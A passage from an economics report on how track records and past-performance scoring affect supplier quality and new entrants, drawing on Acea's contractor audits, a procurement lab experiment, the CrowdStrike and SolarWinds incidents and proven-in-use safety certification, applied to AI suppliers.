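The two models differ in what they assume developers give up for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that safety work uses resources a firm could have spent on speed, so it shrinks when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms. Polborn assumes that restrictions take no resources to impose and only make the product weaker. In that model, a developer with many rivals gains little chance of winning by loosening its restrictions slightly, so it is less willing to add to the risk. Bueno de Mesquita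 and colleagues' 2026 model seems more accurate for work such as testing, which takes staff and computing power. Polborn's 2025 model may fit misuse filters better, since much of their downside is that they refuse honest requests.

Neither model includes customers who leave a careless supplier. Hörner's does, but it leaves out harm to outsiders. For everyday mistakes, the effect of competition therefore depends mainly on whether buyers can see failures and switch easily. If they can, more competitors should make a trusted supplier work harder. For catastrophes that customers can't foresee, the effect depends more on how many developers are seriously racing, how much of the market the first to launch will keep, and whether safety work slows developers down. A new rival could plausibly lead an incumbent to improve its claims assistant while making its most powerful models more dangerous.

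A trusted incumbent might help slow a race by promising to slow down itself. In the AGI model, according to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed causes its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A developer known for keeping its promises to customers might also find it easier to convince competitors. But rivals would need to see how it divided its computing power and staff between speed and safety, and a record of handling insurance claims well would not show them this.

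## What happened when buyers scored past performance

Theory alone can't settle whether buyers who reward a good record get better work or just fewer suppliers. An Italian utility tried scoring its contractors on past performance, and a group of economists tested the practice in a laboratory, where a cheaper newcomer had to decide whether to compete against firms with a record. In both cases, the outcome depended heavily on the score the buyer gave a supplier it had never used.

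### Acea's audits

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome, and hires contractors for the dangerous work of maintaining its power grid. In 2007, after some fatal accidents, it changed how it inspected these contractors. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) follows the results over ten years.

Until then, Acea's engineers had written a memo about each site they visited. From October 2007 they carried tablets with a list of 136 parameters, such as helmets, warning signs, machinery and workers' legal status, and marked each one as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect. A typical visit covered 34 of them. Acea picked the sites at random each week, and picked each three-person team at random from about a dozen engineers, so contractors couldn't easily prepare for a visit or win over an inspector.

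Each parameter had a weight from 2 to 10. A contractor's "reputation index" was the weighted share of checks it had passed over the previous 12 months. Acea had been giving each job to the cheapest bidder, but it planned auctions in which price would count for 75% of a bidder's score and the index for 25%.

Contractors passed about 25% of the checks at first. By the first auction under the new rule, in 2010, they passed more than 80%, and the rate then levelled off at around 90% for the rest of the decade. The pass rate for site safety rose from 31% before contractors knew of the plan to 92% while the scoring rule was in force.

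Acea's initial secrecy helps to rule out the possibility that contractors improved partly because they noticed the tablets and knew they were being watched. Acea began the new audits without telling contractors what they were for, announced the plan on 20 December 2007, and explained it again at four more meetings over the next 13 months. Andreyanov and colleagues tested for sudden changes without specifying dates in advance, and found the first one at the announcement. Contractors also began to take more care over the heavily weighted parameters, which they had been more likely to fail than the others before the announcement and were more likely to pass afterwards.

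Firms trying to raise a score would behave this way, but they might also neglect whatever the list left out. Andreyanov and colleagues therefore looked at blackouts, which didn't count towards the index, and compared Acea with other Italian electricity distributors. After 2007, Acea's customers spent about 43 fewer minutes a year in long blackouts than expected from the comparison, and short blackouts became rarer too. Leaks in Acea's water business, which it had left out of the reform, did not improve relative to other water companies, so a general improvement in Acea's management probably doesn't explain the result. An unrelated improvement on the electricity side still could, because Acea is the only company in the comparison that adopted the audits.

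The paper values the shorter blackouts at €6.6 million a year. It adds €3.5–5.3 million a year for better safety, but that figure is hard to believe. It relies on a rule of thumb from 1931 that links each fatal accident to hundreds of thousands of minor lapses, and it implies that the reform saved two or three lives a year. A search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years.

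Essentially all active contractors improved, including those that rarely won contracts. In an earlier version of the paper, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) concluded that the main problem had been moral hazard. Most firms could have done much better work, but had no reason to while only price mattered and Italy's slow courts made contract penalties useless.

### Who paid for the better work

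In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers have to pay extra for quality. Acea apparently didn't.

Contractors bid in the utility's auctions by offering a discount from a ceiling price. After the announcement, winning discounts rose by 6 to 7 percentage points relative to those at other utilities. Contractors needed audits to build up an index, and only those that won work were audited, so firms probably offered larger discounts to get started. Discounts fell back once most firms had a good index, then rose again by 3 to 5 percentage points under the scoring rule.

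Andreyanov and colleagues isolated the effect of the rule by using 479 bids to estimate contractors' costs, then calculating what would have happened if only price had counted. The average winning discount would have been 27.0%, compared with 26.8% under the scoring rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Winners under the scoring rule had slightly higher costs and made about 12% less profit on each contract. Counting quality helps careful firms with higher costs compete against careless firms with lower costs, so both earn thinner margins.

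On a more pessimistic reading of the price data, the reform cost Acea €2.2 million a year, which is still only a third of the estimated benefit from fewer blackouts. Engineers who advised on the study thought a firm could fix some failures within a month at little cost, for example by providing proper helmets or putting up missing warning signs. A supplier might find it much harder to fix an AI model's errors.

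The contractors, however, had paid for improvements before the scoring rule took effect, and then earned less from each job they won. They complained, and Acea's lawyers disagreed about whether Italian and European law allowed a buyer to score bidders as well as their bids. In 2011, after 13 months and 35 auctions, Acea dropped the index from its auctions and went back to choosing on price. It kept the audits and gave its inspectors the power to suspend work if they found major problems.

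Compliance stayed high, so the prospect of winning future auctions can't have been the only reason for it. The threat of suspension may have kept contractors compliant instead. They had also bought the equipment and trained their workers by then, so they would have saved little by going back to their old practices.

### Who stopped bidding

Of the 70 firms that bid for Acea's work before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only 3 new firms bid afterwards. At first glance, this is what critics of track records would predict.

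Andreyanov and colleagues give several reasons for not blaming the reform for the departure of the 36 firms. The firms left gradually, without a surge when Acea announced its plan. Their earlier winning bids were similar to those of the firms that stayed. The departing firms were smaller on average, but the difference could be due to chance, and the pattern was similar at Turin's utility, which had made no such change. The number of bids per auction held steady at about 11, because the remaining firms bid almost twice as often.

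Another reason is that Turin lost bidders at a similar rate. Among the firms the study could trace in Italy's company register, 24 of 40 stopped bidding at Acea and 26 of 45 stopped bidding in Turin. It may be normal in this trade for a buyer to lose more than half of its bidders over several years.

This is decent evidence that the reform didn't drive firms away, but much weaker evidence about whether it kept new firms out. The study doesn't report how many newcomers Turin attracted, so we can't tell whether three is low. The index also affected awards for only 13 months, which is a short time to detect a barrier to entry.

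Acea had tried not to create one. If a firm had been through fewer than seven audits in the past year, it received the average index of the bidders in that auction. The formula shows how much this starting score was worth:

score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × index

A typical winner offered a 27% discount and had an index of 90%, which gave it a score of 42.75. The average index among all bidders was about 88%.

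- A newcomer with the average index could match the typical winner by offering a discount of 27.7%.
- A newcomer with an index of zero would have had to offer 57%.

The typical winner's costs were about 72% of the ceiling price. A newcomer with the same costs and an index of zero would have had to do its first job for 43% of the ceiling price, at a heavy loss. In Shapiro's model, newcomers take a loss like this to become trusted. Acea's starting score removed nearly all of this loss.

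### A newcomer in the laboratory

Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) tested different starting scores directly in *Past performance and entry in procurement*. They had 243 people in Rome play firms bidding for contracts in groups of three. The groups changed after every round, and each session lasted 12 to 15 rounds, one of which determined the players' earnings.

Each round had three auctions, and the lowest bid won each one. Two established firms competed in all three. The third player, the entrant, watched the first two auctions, then chose between bidding in the last one and taking a guaranteed €1.00. The winner of each auction chose between good work, which cost €2.00, and bad work, which cost an established firm €1.50 but the entrant only €0.125.

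In one version of the game, quality earned no reward. In the other three, if an established firm did good work in one auction and won again in the next, the buyer paid it double its bid. The entrant, which had no record, received no bonus in one of these three versions, a bonus of half its bid in another, and the same doubling as a firm with a good record in the third.

Suppose an established firm did good work in the second auction. No firm has a financial reason to do good work in the third, because no auction follows it. The established firm can therefore bid as little as €0.75 and break even, since the buyer will pay it double its bid, and the resulting €1.50 covers the cost of bad work. To win, the entrant also has to bid about €0.75.

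- With no starting score, the entrant receives €0.75 and keeps at most €0.625 after its costs. It does better by staying out and taking €1.00.
- With a middling starting score, it receives €1.125 and keeps €1.00, so it has nothing to gain or lose by entering.
- With the top starting score, it receives €1.50 and keeps €1.375, so it enters.

So an entrant with no starting score stays away, even though it could do the job for a twelfth of its rival's cost. This gives the established firm a second reason to do good work, because spending an extra €0.50 on quality in the second auction can keep the entrant out and earn the firm about €1.50 in the third. An entrant with the top starting score will come in anyway, so the theory predicts that the established firm will do bad work in the second auction. A buyer would then have to choose between helping new firms enter and getting good work from the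 firms it already uses.

| | No reward for quality | No starting score | Middling starting score | Top starting score |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Entrants that chose to bid | 61% | 42% | 69% | 67% |
| Good work in the second auction | 9% | 57% | 49% | 60% |
| Good work across all three auctions | 11% | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average price the buyer paid | €1.90 | €2.08 | €1.98 | €2.14 |

The players didn't behave as the theory predicted, and the buyer could attract entrants without giving up good work. Good work was about as common when the entrant started with the top score as when it started with none. Entrants with a starting score were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to bid than entrants in the version that had no reward for quality. The middling score didn't clearly raise the price, but the top score raised it by about an eighth.

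Entry was 19 points lower when newcomers started with nothing, but this result is less certain than the others. Butler and colleagues ran only two sessions of that version, and people in the same session influence one another, so the fall isn't statistically significant. It does fit the arithmetic. Established firms did bad work in the second auction 43% of the time, and in those cases it pays to enter even without a starting score. An entry rate of 42% is therefore about what the theory implies. (Some of this may be luck, because entering always pays in the version with no reward for quality, yet only 61% of entrants did it.)

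Experience seems to have made the barrier worse. After the tenth round, entrants with no starting score were 33 percentage points less likely to bid than those in the version with no reward for quality, a statistically significant gap. By then, entrants with a middling or top starting score were no more likely to bid than those in the no-reward version. In the long run, a starting score may therefore only cancel out the barrier that rewarding past performance creates, without attracting extra firms.

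The experiment shows that a starting score can let in a cheaper firm, but it did not test whether one would let in a more careful firm, which is the kind of newcomer that matters most for safety. The entrant had lower costs than the incumbent only when it did bad work, and the game ended before it could benefit from a good record, so it had no financial reason to take care.

Grossman and Horn's objection to subsidising newcomers also applies here, because an unearned score helps a firm that plans to cut corners as much as it helps an honest one. Acea's version limited this problem because a firm that won work soon had seven audits and an index of its own.

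### The American argument over "neutral" ratings

The US government has spent three decades trying to decide how to score the past performance of firms that have no track record. A 1994 law led federal agencies to record how contractors performed and to consider those records when awarding later contracts. Under a 1995 rule in the Federal Register, officials could not normally reject a firm just because it had no relevant history. Federal regulations also require agencies to rate such a firm neither favourably nor unfavourably on past performance.

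Giving newcomers a neutral rating is hard in practice. Route Fifty's *Bid evaluations should avoid a neutral rating for past performance* (1997) criticized the idea soon after it appeared. Wherever evaluators rank a newcomer, they help it against some rivals and hurt it against others. Acea's average score did little harm because nearly all the bidders had a good index. In a market where records varied widely, an average score would put newcomers at a serious disadvantage against the best firms and give them an unearned advantage over the worst.

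Officials can also treat a neutral rating as a reason to reject a bidder. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, reproduces a ruling that an agency improperly excluded a bidder called Xtreme from the final stage of a competition solely because of its neutral rating. Xtreme had offered the lowest price, and its overall rating was higher than that of one firm the agency kept in.

Two senators, Joseph Lieberman and Jon Tester, asked for an investigation into whether past-performance scores were shutting out new and small businesses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined dozens of contract awards in 2011 and found only one, according to Butler and colleagues, in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. This could mean that officials rarely judged newcomers unfairly, or that newcomers had learned not to bid. Investigators can't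 tell which explanation is right by studying only the firms that bid.

The European Union was more worried that public buyers would use bidders' records to favour local firms over newcomers from other member states. Its rules long prevented buyers, with minor exceptions, from comparing those records. According to Todesco's *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids*, a 2014 directive allowed buyers to use past performance to limit who could take part.

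American policy has recently moved towards making it easier to compete without a government record. In June 2026 the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, pointed to a significant 20-year fall in the number of businesses in the federal market. Past-performance rules are only one possible cause, but *FY26 NDAA*, by the law firm Taft, describes them as a long-standing barrier to defence work.

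The defence act for 2026 tries to lower this barrier. According to another law firm, PilieroMazza, the act gave the Defense Secretary a year to issue guidance on when to accept commercial work as a track record and how to check references from private customers. Crowell & Moring's *Govt contracts policies to watch in 2026* explains that the guidance must also cover other ways of judging a bidder, such as demonstrations and tests of its technology. These alternatives would suit AI start-ups, which often sell things that nobody has bought before. But officials would still need some evidence from repeated use, which a demonstration can't provide.

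### Scoring an AI supplier

An insurer could copy much of what Acea did. It could pick recorded calls at random and check whether its AI claims assistant confirmed the caller's identity, wrote down the right vehicle and transferred the caller to a person when asked. The supplier wouldn't know which calls the insurer would check. In the running example, raising the chance of catching careless work from 5% to 40% per period would make it possible again for the insurer to get careful work from the supplier.

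An insurer would find it harder to write the list of checks for an AI assistant. Acea's engineers knew from experience what goes wrong when people dig up a power cable, but callers can say anything to an AI assistant, and it can fail in ways nobody thought to list. Acea's contractors also improved most on the work that earned them points, and a software supplier could tune its system to the checklist at least as easily. The insurer would so need its own equivalent of Acea's blackout data, such as complaints and reopened claims, and would have to keep that data out of the score.

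Acea's approach looks most useful for rare disasters. Four deaths in 15 years are far too few to rate dozens of contractors on, but inspectors can count missing helmets every day. An insurer that can't measure a once-in-forty-years failure could check whether its supplier tests every update before release, or whether the assistant can approve a large payment without a human. The weakness is that it is much less clear which precautions prevent the worst AI failures than what a helmet does.

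Acea also included the safety of its contractors' employees in the score, though they were not parties to the sale. It did so partly because its public ownership made deaths on its sites a particular concern. Buyers can choose to reward safety for outsiders. An insurer might do so for its policyholders, though probably not for people it doesn't insure.

Acea had bargaining power that most AI customers lack. It was the largest buyer in its market and awarded around 43 contracts a year, so a contractor could expect a poor index to hurt its bids soon. A single insurer is a small customer to a large model provider, and if it signs a three-year contract, a bad score in the first month won't hurt the supplier's business until the contract comes up for renewal. The insurer could make suppliers compete more often by dividing its claims among several of them and moving work towards the better ones.

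Insurers could also share their audits. Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, in *Should I Share or Should I Not?*, study whether public agencies should share their blacklists of poor contractors. Sharing increases the punishment, because a firm that performs poorly for one agency loses access to all of them. For AI suppliers, a shared score would also let a newcomer take a good record from one insurer to the next. But a start-up with an unlucky first year would struggle to get a second chance.

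Acea's index covered 12 months of work, and an AI provider may replace the model that earned its score within that time. The insurer could restart the score with each new model, but then even the most established provider would need a starting score each time, just as a newcomer does.

That starting score should be more generous when a bad supplier could do less harm before anyone noticed. In the laboratory, a buyer who received bad work lost only the price, and at Acea an inspector could visit on any day of the job. An insurer might accept certification in place of a record, or it might give an unproven supplier the average score for cracked windscreen claims but no score for house fire claims.

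## Enterprise software: do customers leave after a failure?

Acea could deduct points from a contractor within weeks if its workers lacked helmets. Most companies that buy software don't score their suppliers this way, and their main way to punish a careless one is to let its contract lapse. Few customers did so after two of the best-known software failures of recent years.

### From shortlist to renewal

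Suppose a large insurer wants new claims software. It first draws up a shortlist from names its staff already know, recommendations from other insurers, and review sites. Jain (2026), in *AI Adoption in Software Market*, reports that buyers who were happy with their software relied more on experts and review sites, while disappointed buyers often relied on AI tools and forums such as Reddit. The publisher, Gartner Digital Markets, runs review sites and wants suppliers to appear on them. A start-up with no reviews may miss the shortlist without ever learning of the contract.

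The insurer then sends each supplier a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions about who can see the insurer's data, how the supplier tests updates and what breaches it has had. Suppliers can answer some of them with security certificates. An established supplier employs people to fill in these forms. A start-up can truthfully report that it has never had a breach, but this proves little if nobody has tried to attack it.

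The insurer then calls reference customers. It wants to hear from companies of its own size with the same legacy systems and regulators, so a newcomer must already have a large insurer as a customer to win one.

A pilot gives the newcomer its best chance, because the insurer can judge results on its own claims. Forrester, a research company that sells advice to software suppliers, surveyed nearly 18,000 business buyers in 2025. According to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, more than 60% had bought some form of trial, but only slightly more than a third planned to move to the full version with the same provider. A start-up that can afford three pilots, each with a one-in-three chance of success, has about a 30% chance of losing all three.

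The supplier's track record matters again when the insurer negotiates the contract, because the insurer wants a supplier that can pay for serious failures and will still be in business five years later. A promise of $50 million in compensation means little from a company with $5 million in the bank. At renewal, the insurer has its own record of how the software performed, but it also has to consider the cost of switching.

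Large buying groups make all this harder for a newcomer. Forrester found that an average of 13 insiders and nine outsiders influence a purchase, and that buying groups have 14 members when the product includes generative AI, compared with seven when it doesn't. If any member can veto a supplier, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to one they have never heard of, an unknown supplier has a 70% chance of being approved by a group of seven but only a 49% chance with a group of 14. Real committees rarely give everyone a veto, but any member can ask who else uses the product.

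### The safe choice

The manager who signs the contract has personal reasons to prefer an established supplier. Suppose the established supplier and a newcomer each have a 5% chance of a serious failure. If the established supplier fails, her boss blames bad luck, since most of the industry chose the same product, and the harm to her career is equivalent to losing about $20,000. If the newcomer fails, her boss asks why she took the risk, and the harm is equivalent to losing $100,000.

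The manager's expected loss is $1,000 with the familiar supplier and $5,000 with the newcomer, although the company faces the same risk with either. The newcomer would have to cut its chance of failure to 1% to make her indifferent between them. A lower price helps the newcomer less than it should, because the company keeps the savings while she takes the blame for a failure. Her employer could correct this by judging her on the evidence she had when she chose, but it would have to resist blaming her after a bad failure.

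There is little direct evidence on how much fear of blame affects software purchases, though "Nobody ever got fired for buying IBM" was a cliché of the computer trade for decades. Forrester describes buyers who want decisions "they can defend" and who believe that larger buying groups lower their risk, but it doesn't measure what they fear. In August 2025, Jain surveyed 3,385 people involved in buying business software in 11 countries. 69% took a balanced approach to adopting AI, wanting both innovation and reliability, and 24% were willing to accept some risk for an advantage over competitors. Among buyers disappointed with their software, 33% had adopted AI aggressively, compared with 17% of satisfied buyers. Caution may have led to better purchases, or aggressive adopters may have attempted harder projects. In another survey, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 65% of companies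 said they preferred incumbents.

If every manager makes the safe choice, they all end up with the same supplier. One mistake by that supplier can then hit them all at once, which makes the choice even easier to defend because everyone else was hit too.

### The value of a machine already in the building

Greenstein (1990) measured the incumbent's advantage in an older market, the mainframe computers that US federal agencies bought from 1972 to 1983. The working paper, *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, became a journal article in 1993. Greenstein compared each office's inventory from year to year to find out what it had bought, and left out machines designed specially for government.

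Federal offices that had used only one supplier's systems usually bought from it again. Honeywell kept 84% of these purchases, Univac 73% and Burroughs 60%. IBM kept only 56%, although about 90% of its private customers stayed loyal in industry surveys. Many people in the industry blamed politics. Congressman Jack Brooks, who sat on the committee that oversaw federal computer purchases, wanted more competition and had a reputation for delaying orders for IBM systems.

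Greenstein tested this with a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how features of the buyer and the supplier change each supplier's odds of winning. The model covered 559 purchases from the five largest suppliers and controlled for the size of the new system, the kind of work it would do and the branch of government buying it.

IBM's problem was largely technical. Over 40% of the purchases by its existing users came from offices that still had machines from its 1400 series, which dated from the early 1960s. Programs written for these machines didn't run properly on the 360 and 370 ranges that replaced them. IBM offered software that imitated the old machines, but government auditors recommended redesigning the programs instead. A customer that stayed with IBM therefore still faced much of the cost of switching to another supplier.

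Suppose five suppliers are otherwise equally attractive, so each would win 20% of the time. On Greenstein's estimates, and ignoring the size of the installation, a supplier other than IBM would win about 73% of the time if the office already had a two-and-a-half-year-old system from that supplier. IBM would win about 67% of the time if the office had an IBM 360 or 370 of that age, but only about 16% if it had an incompatible IBM system of the same age, no better than a supplier with no system there.

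This counts against the idea that repeat business reflects trust in a company. Trust in IBM should have helped it sell new machines to owners of old ones, but sales depended on whether the owners' programs would still run. Greenstein cautions that nobody can fully separate switching costs from satisfaction in data like these. Offices that still had a 1400 in the 1970s may have been unhappy with IBM for leaving them with it.

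Once an office had a supplier, the amount it had spent with that supplier made little difference. This would make sense if most of the cost of switching is a one-off expense, such as retraining staff on a new operating system. Similarly, an AI supplier's first project with an insurer might provide much of its protection against competitors.

Government agencies buying computer systems often added the estimated cost of conversion to a newcomer's bid. This prevents wasteful switching, but an incumbent that knows $1 million will be added to its rival's bid can raise its own by nearly as much. In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1989) analysed this trade-off and found the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient.

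### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world, about 8.5 million of them according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike outage is causing businesses to switch security vendors*. The outage is a strong test of reputation because customers noticed it at once and knew whose product had failed.

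That August, the German digital industry association Bitkom and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) surveyed 331 affected companies. Bitkom's *Crowdstrike* (2024) reports that the companies directly hit by the update lost an average of a third of their PCs and half of their servers, and needed two days to recover fully. Forty per cent of them let down their own customers as a result. Three-quarters got no outside help with the repairs, and only 9% got help from CrowdStrike. Nearly half of the companies surveyed were affected through a supplier, business partner or customer, and those affected only in this way may have had no CrowdStrike contract to cancel.

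In a survey after the CrowdStrike outage, 4% of respondents had changed security supplier and another 6% planned to. Even if all of these were direct victims of the outage, they would make up only 16% of that group. A fifth of respondents meant to change how they chose suppliers, but 64% thought that nobody could completely prevent such incidents, a belief that would suit managers who had chosen CrowdStrike. Help Net Security's *Organizations are changing cybersecurity providers in wake of Crowdstrike outage* (2024) notes the BSI's warning that the survey was not representative. The survey also took place within six weeks of the outage, before many contracts had come up for renewal.

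CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and longer subscriptions at no charge, and reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue in the months that followed. It had more trouble making new sales. The table shows the yearly subscription revenue it added in selected quarters, after subtracting cancellations.

| Quarter ending | Yearly revenue added | Total |
|--|--|--|
| October 2024 | $153 million | $4.0 billion |
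| April 2025 | $194 million | $4.4 billion |
| July 2025 | $220 million | $4.7 billion |
| October 2025 | $265 million | $4.9 billion |
| July 2026 | $333 million | $5.8 billion |
| October 2026 | $419 million | $6.3 billion |

The October 2024 and July 2025 figures were calculated from later growth rates. CrowdStrike did not report a return to year-on-year growth in these additions until the quarter to July 2025. The 73% rise to October 2025, highlighted in The National CIO Review's *Record ARR Growth Validates CrowdStrike’s Platform-Led Security Strategy*, looks so large partly because the quarter after the outage was so poor. By the autumn of 2026 the company was healthy enough to agree to buy a rival, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion in shares, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

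The outage still cost CrowdStrike money. Quartr's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) attributes part of the company's $110 million net loss in the quarter ending April 2025 to the outage. Delta Air Lines sued in October 2024, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* also lists several shareholder suits.

CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to all its customers at once. After the outage, it also began to release such updates in stages and let customers decide when to install them. These changes can't be credited to customers alone, because the BSI was in direct contact with the company from the day of the outage. The BSI also drew up its own measures, including a push for security software that needs less control over the operating system, so that a mistake does less damage.

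It is difficult to tell how much more CrowdStrike spends on preventing failures, because its accounts combine testing and new products under research and development. It spent $444 million on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 26% (CrowdStrike, 2026).

### The SolarWinds hack

SolarWinds makes software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which gave them a way into the networks of customers that installed the updates. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. The code had been spreading for months when FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered it that December. Customers could not see this failure in their everyday use of the software.

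After it was hacked, SolarWinds forecast that 2021 renewals of its maintenance contracts, which cover updates and support, would fall from the usual rate of more than 90% to the low to mid 80s. In the first quarter, 87% of customers renewed, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*. SolarWinds told investors that the rate for the whole year was 88%, and by early 2022 it was reporting 91%. So for about a year, roughly four or five more customers in every hundred left than usual, and then the effect faded.

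New customers were warier. Fortune (2021) reported that SolarWinds' total revenue in the third quarter of 2021 was down only 1.9% on the year before. But combined revenue from licences and maintenance fell 6% to $149 million, while maintenance revenue alone rose slightly to $120 million, so revenue from new licences must have fallen by about a quarter. The hack explains only part of this fall. Licence sales had been declining for two years, and SolarWinds also blamed the pandemic, its move towards subscriptions, and its decision to prioritise keeping customers over making quick sales.

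That decision suggests the threat of losing customers had some effect. SolarWinds redesigned the way it builds software so it could compare versions made in separate environments and notice if an attacker had tampered with one. It also set up a programme inviting developers to look for flaws. Chief executive Sudhakar Ramakrishna argued for openness about the hack, saying problems grow when a company puts its "head in the sand".

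### Loyal or locked in?

Both companies kept nearly all their customers. Customers may have stayed because they were locked in, or because they believed the supplier had dealt with the problem and would be more careful in future. The companies earned their renewals by improving only in the second case.

New sales suffered more than renewals, which suggests lock-in, since newcomers to a product have no switching costs. But the gap could also reflect existing customers' years of good service, which other buyers didn't have to weigh against the news of one disaster. A SolarWinds customer that dropped its maintenance contract would also have lost access to security fixes when it most wanted them.

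CrowdStrike's recovery offers some evidence that customers stay because they are satisfied. In the quarter to July 2026, it sold a record amount to new customers, who were free to choose a rival, and its retention rates rose. Many contracts from before the outage would have expired by then, so customers weren't staying only because they were under contract. However, chief executive George Kurtz attributed the boom to companies realising that they need security for AI, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking. Growth across the whole market could raise CrowdStrike's sales whether or not customers had forgiven the outage, so a comparison with rivals' growth would be more informative.

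A better test would compare customers who could leave easily, such as those using one CrowdStrike product, with those who couldn't, such as those using eight. About half of CrowdStrike's subscribers use six or more of its products, and a quarter use eight or more. If lock-in explains why customers stayed, then among companies whose computers crashed, those with one product should have left far more often than before the outage, and those with eight only slightly more often. If customers stayed because they were satisfied, departures should have remained low in both groups. CrowdStrike must have these figures but doesn't publish them.

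Researchers could also study customers who have to move anyway, as owners of the IBM 1400 did. If a supplier retires a product and its customers choose its replacement over a rival's equally compatible one, they are probably content. A survey could also ask customers how much cheaper a rival would have to be before they switched, which would reveal more than asking whether they planned to switch.

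The extra products CrowdStrike gave away as an apology may have strengthened the lock-in, because a customer that accepts them has more to replace if it leaves. By July 2026, CrowdStrike's flexible licences, which encourage customers to buy more of their security from it, covered $2.29 billion of its $5.84 billion in yearly subscriptions, twice as much as a year earlier. An insurer that accepts free AI services after its claims assistant fails might also have more to replace if it wants to switch at its next renewal.

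In both cases, most of the lost business would have come from new customers. Maintenance contracts brought in about two-thirds of SolarWinds' revenue, which limited its losses. Fast-growing AI developers have less of this protection for now, but they will gain more as their growth slows and renewals make up more of their revenue.

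## Industrial automation: how much operation counts as proof

Buyers of industrial equipment ask for proof of reliability in advance, because a failure in a robot's safety controls might kill someone. They can't wait to discover a fault the way CrowdStrike's customers did, when a faulty update crashed their computers. Engineers have worked out how many hours of past operation this proof requires. A supplier with a thousand machines in use can collect those hours in months, while a newcomer might need decades.

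### Safety integrity levels

Suppose a factory puts a robot arm behind a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the arm when a worker reaches through them. The company building the installation has to decide how dependable the curtain must be, based on how badly the arm could hurt someone and how often people come near it. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics and software, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for this purpose.

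The levels limit dangerous failures. If a light curtain stops the arm for no reason, the factory loses some production, but if it fails to stop the arm, a worker could lose her hand. For a safety function in frequent use, SIL 1 permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, SIL 2 fewer than one in a million, and SIL 3 fewer than one in 10 million. The factory needn't measure these rates itself, because it can buy a light curtain and a controller that an independent assessor has certified to the right level.

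*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes two ways for a supplier to meet the standard. The usual way is to follow the standard's rules throughout development. A start-up with no customers can do this, so this route rewards safety work directly. The other way, "proven in use", relies on the operating history of a product that wasn't developed under those rules.

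*How Operational History Can Justify Safety Integrity Level Capability* (2026) describes the second way as one of the most demanding, though manufacturers often assume it is easier. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* adds that a supplier with a good history must still calculate how often its hardware will fail at random and follow the rules on how the system must react to a fault. For existing software, an IEC (2016) specification covers proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

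### Three million hours without a failure

If a component fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λ*n*). After *n* hours without one, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λ*n*) to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/*n*. This is the same rule that limited what an insurer could learn from a flawless trial, with hours in place of claims.

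Showing that the failure rate is below one per million hours therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours. A supplier with 1,000 units running day and night accumulates those hours in 125 days, while a supplier with 10 units needs 34 years.

For each level, the standard's table requires enough operating hours to rule out a failure rate above one-tenth of that level's maximum. Analog Devices suggests this may be because a component is only part of a safety function and should account for only part of the permitted risk.

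| Level claimed | Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | Time with 1,000 units | Time with 10 units |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 125 days | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34 years | 3,425 years |

A lower standard of proof wouldn't help the newcomer much. The car industry's equivalent, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which cuts the 30 million hours to 12 million, but ten units would still take 137 years to accumulate that many.

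These hours do keep bad products out. A controller that failed ten times in a million hours would have practically no chance of running for 3 million without a failure. But among products good enough to pass, the size of the fleet matters more than the quality of the work. Suppose a newcomer's controller really fails once in a billion hours and an incumbent's once in 10 million. If both get through a year without a failure, the incumbent's 1,000 units show a rate below one in 2.9 million hours, but the newcomer's 10 units show only a rate below one in 29,000, even though its controller is 100 times safer.

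A single unlucky failure also delays the newcomer more. It raises the requirement from 3 million hours to 4.7 million, which takes the incumbent another 73 days and the newcomer another 20 years. Some engineers would require the supplier to fix the fault and restart the count from zero.

### What the hours assume

The arithmetic works only if every unit runs the same version under the same conditions and owners report every dangerous failure. Analog Devices lists many ways these assumptions can fail. Some shipped units may be sitting in storerooms as spares. A backup system may hide a failure, or a restart may clear a glitch, so nobody reports it. If customers report only one dangerous failure in ten, the supplier needs 30 million hours without a reported dangerous failure, rather than 3 million, to support the same claim. A supplier that relies on its record also has an incentive not to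 make reporting failures easy.

Adding up the hours of many units can mislead as well. A thousand units that each run for 125 days would never reveal a software counter that overflows after 200 days.

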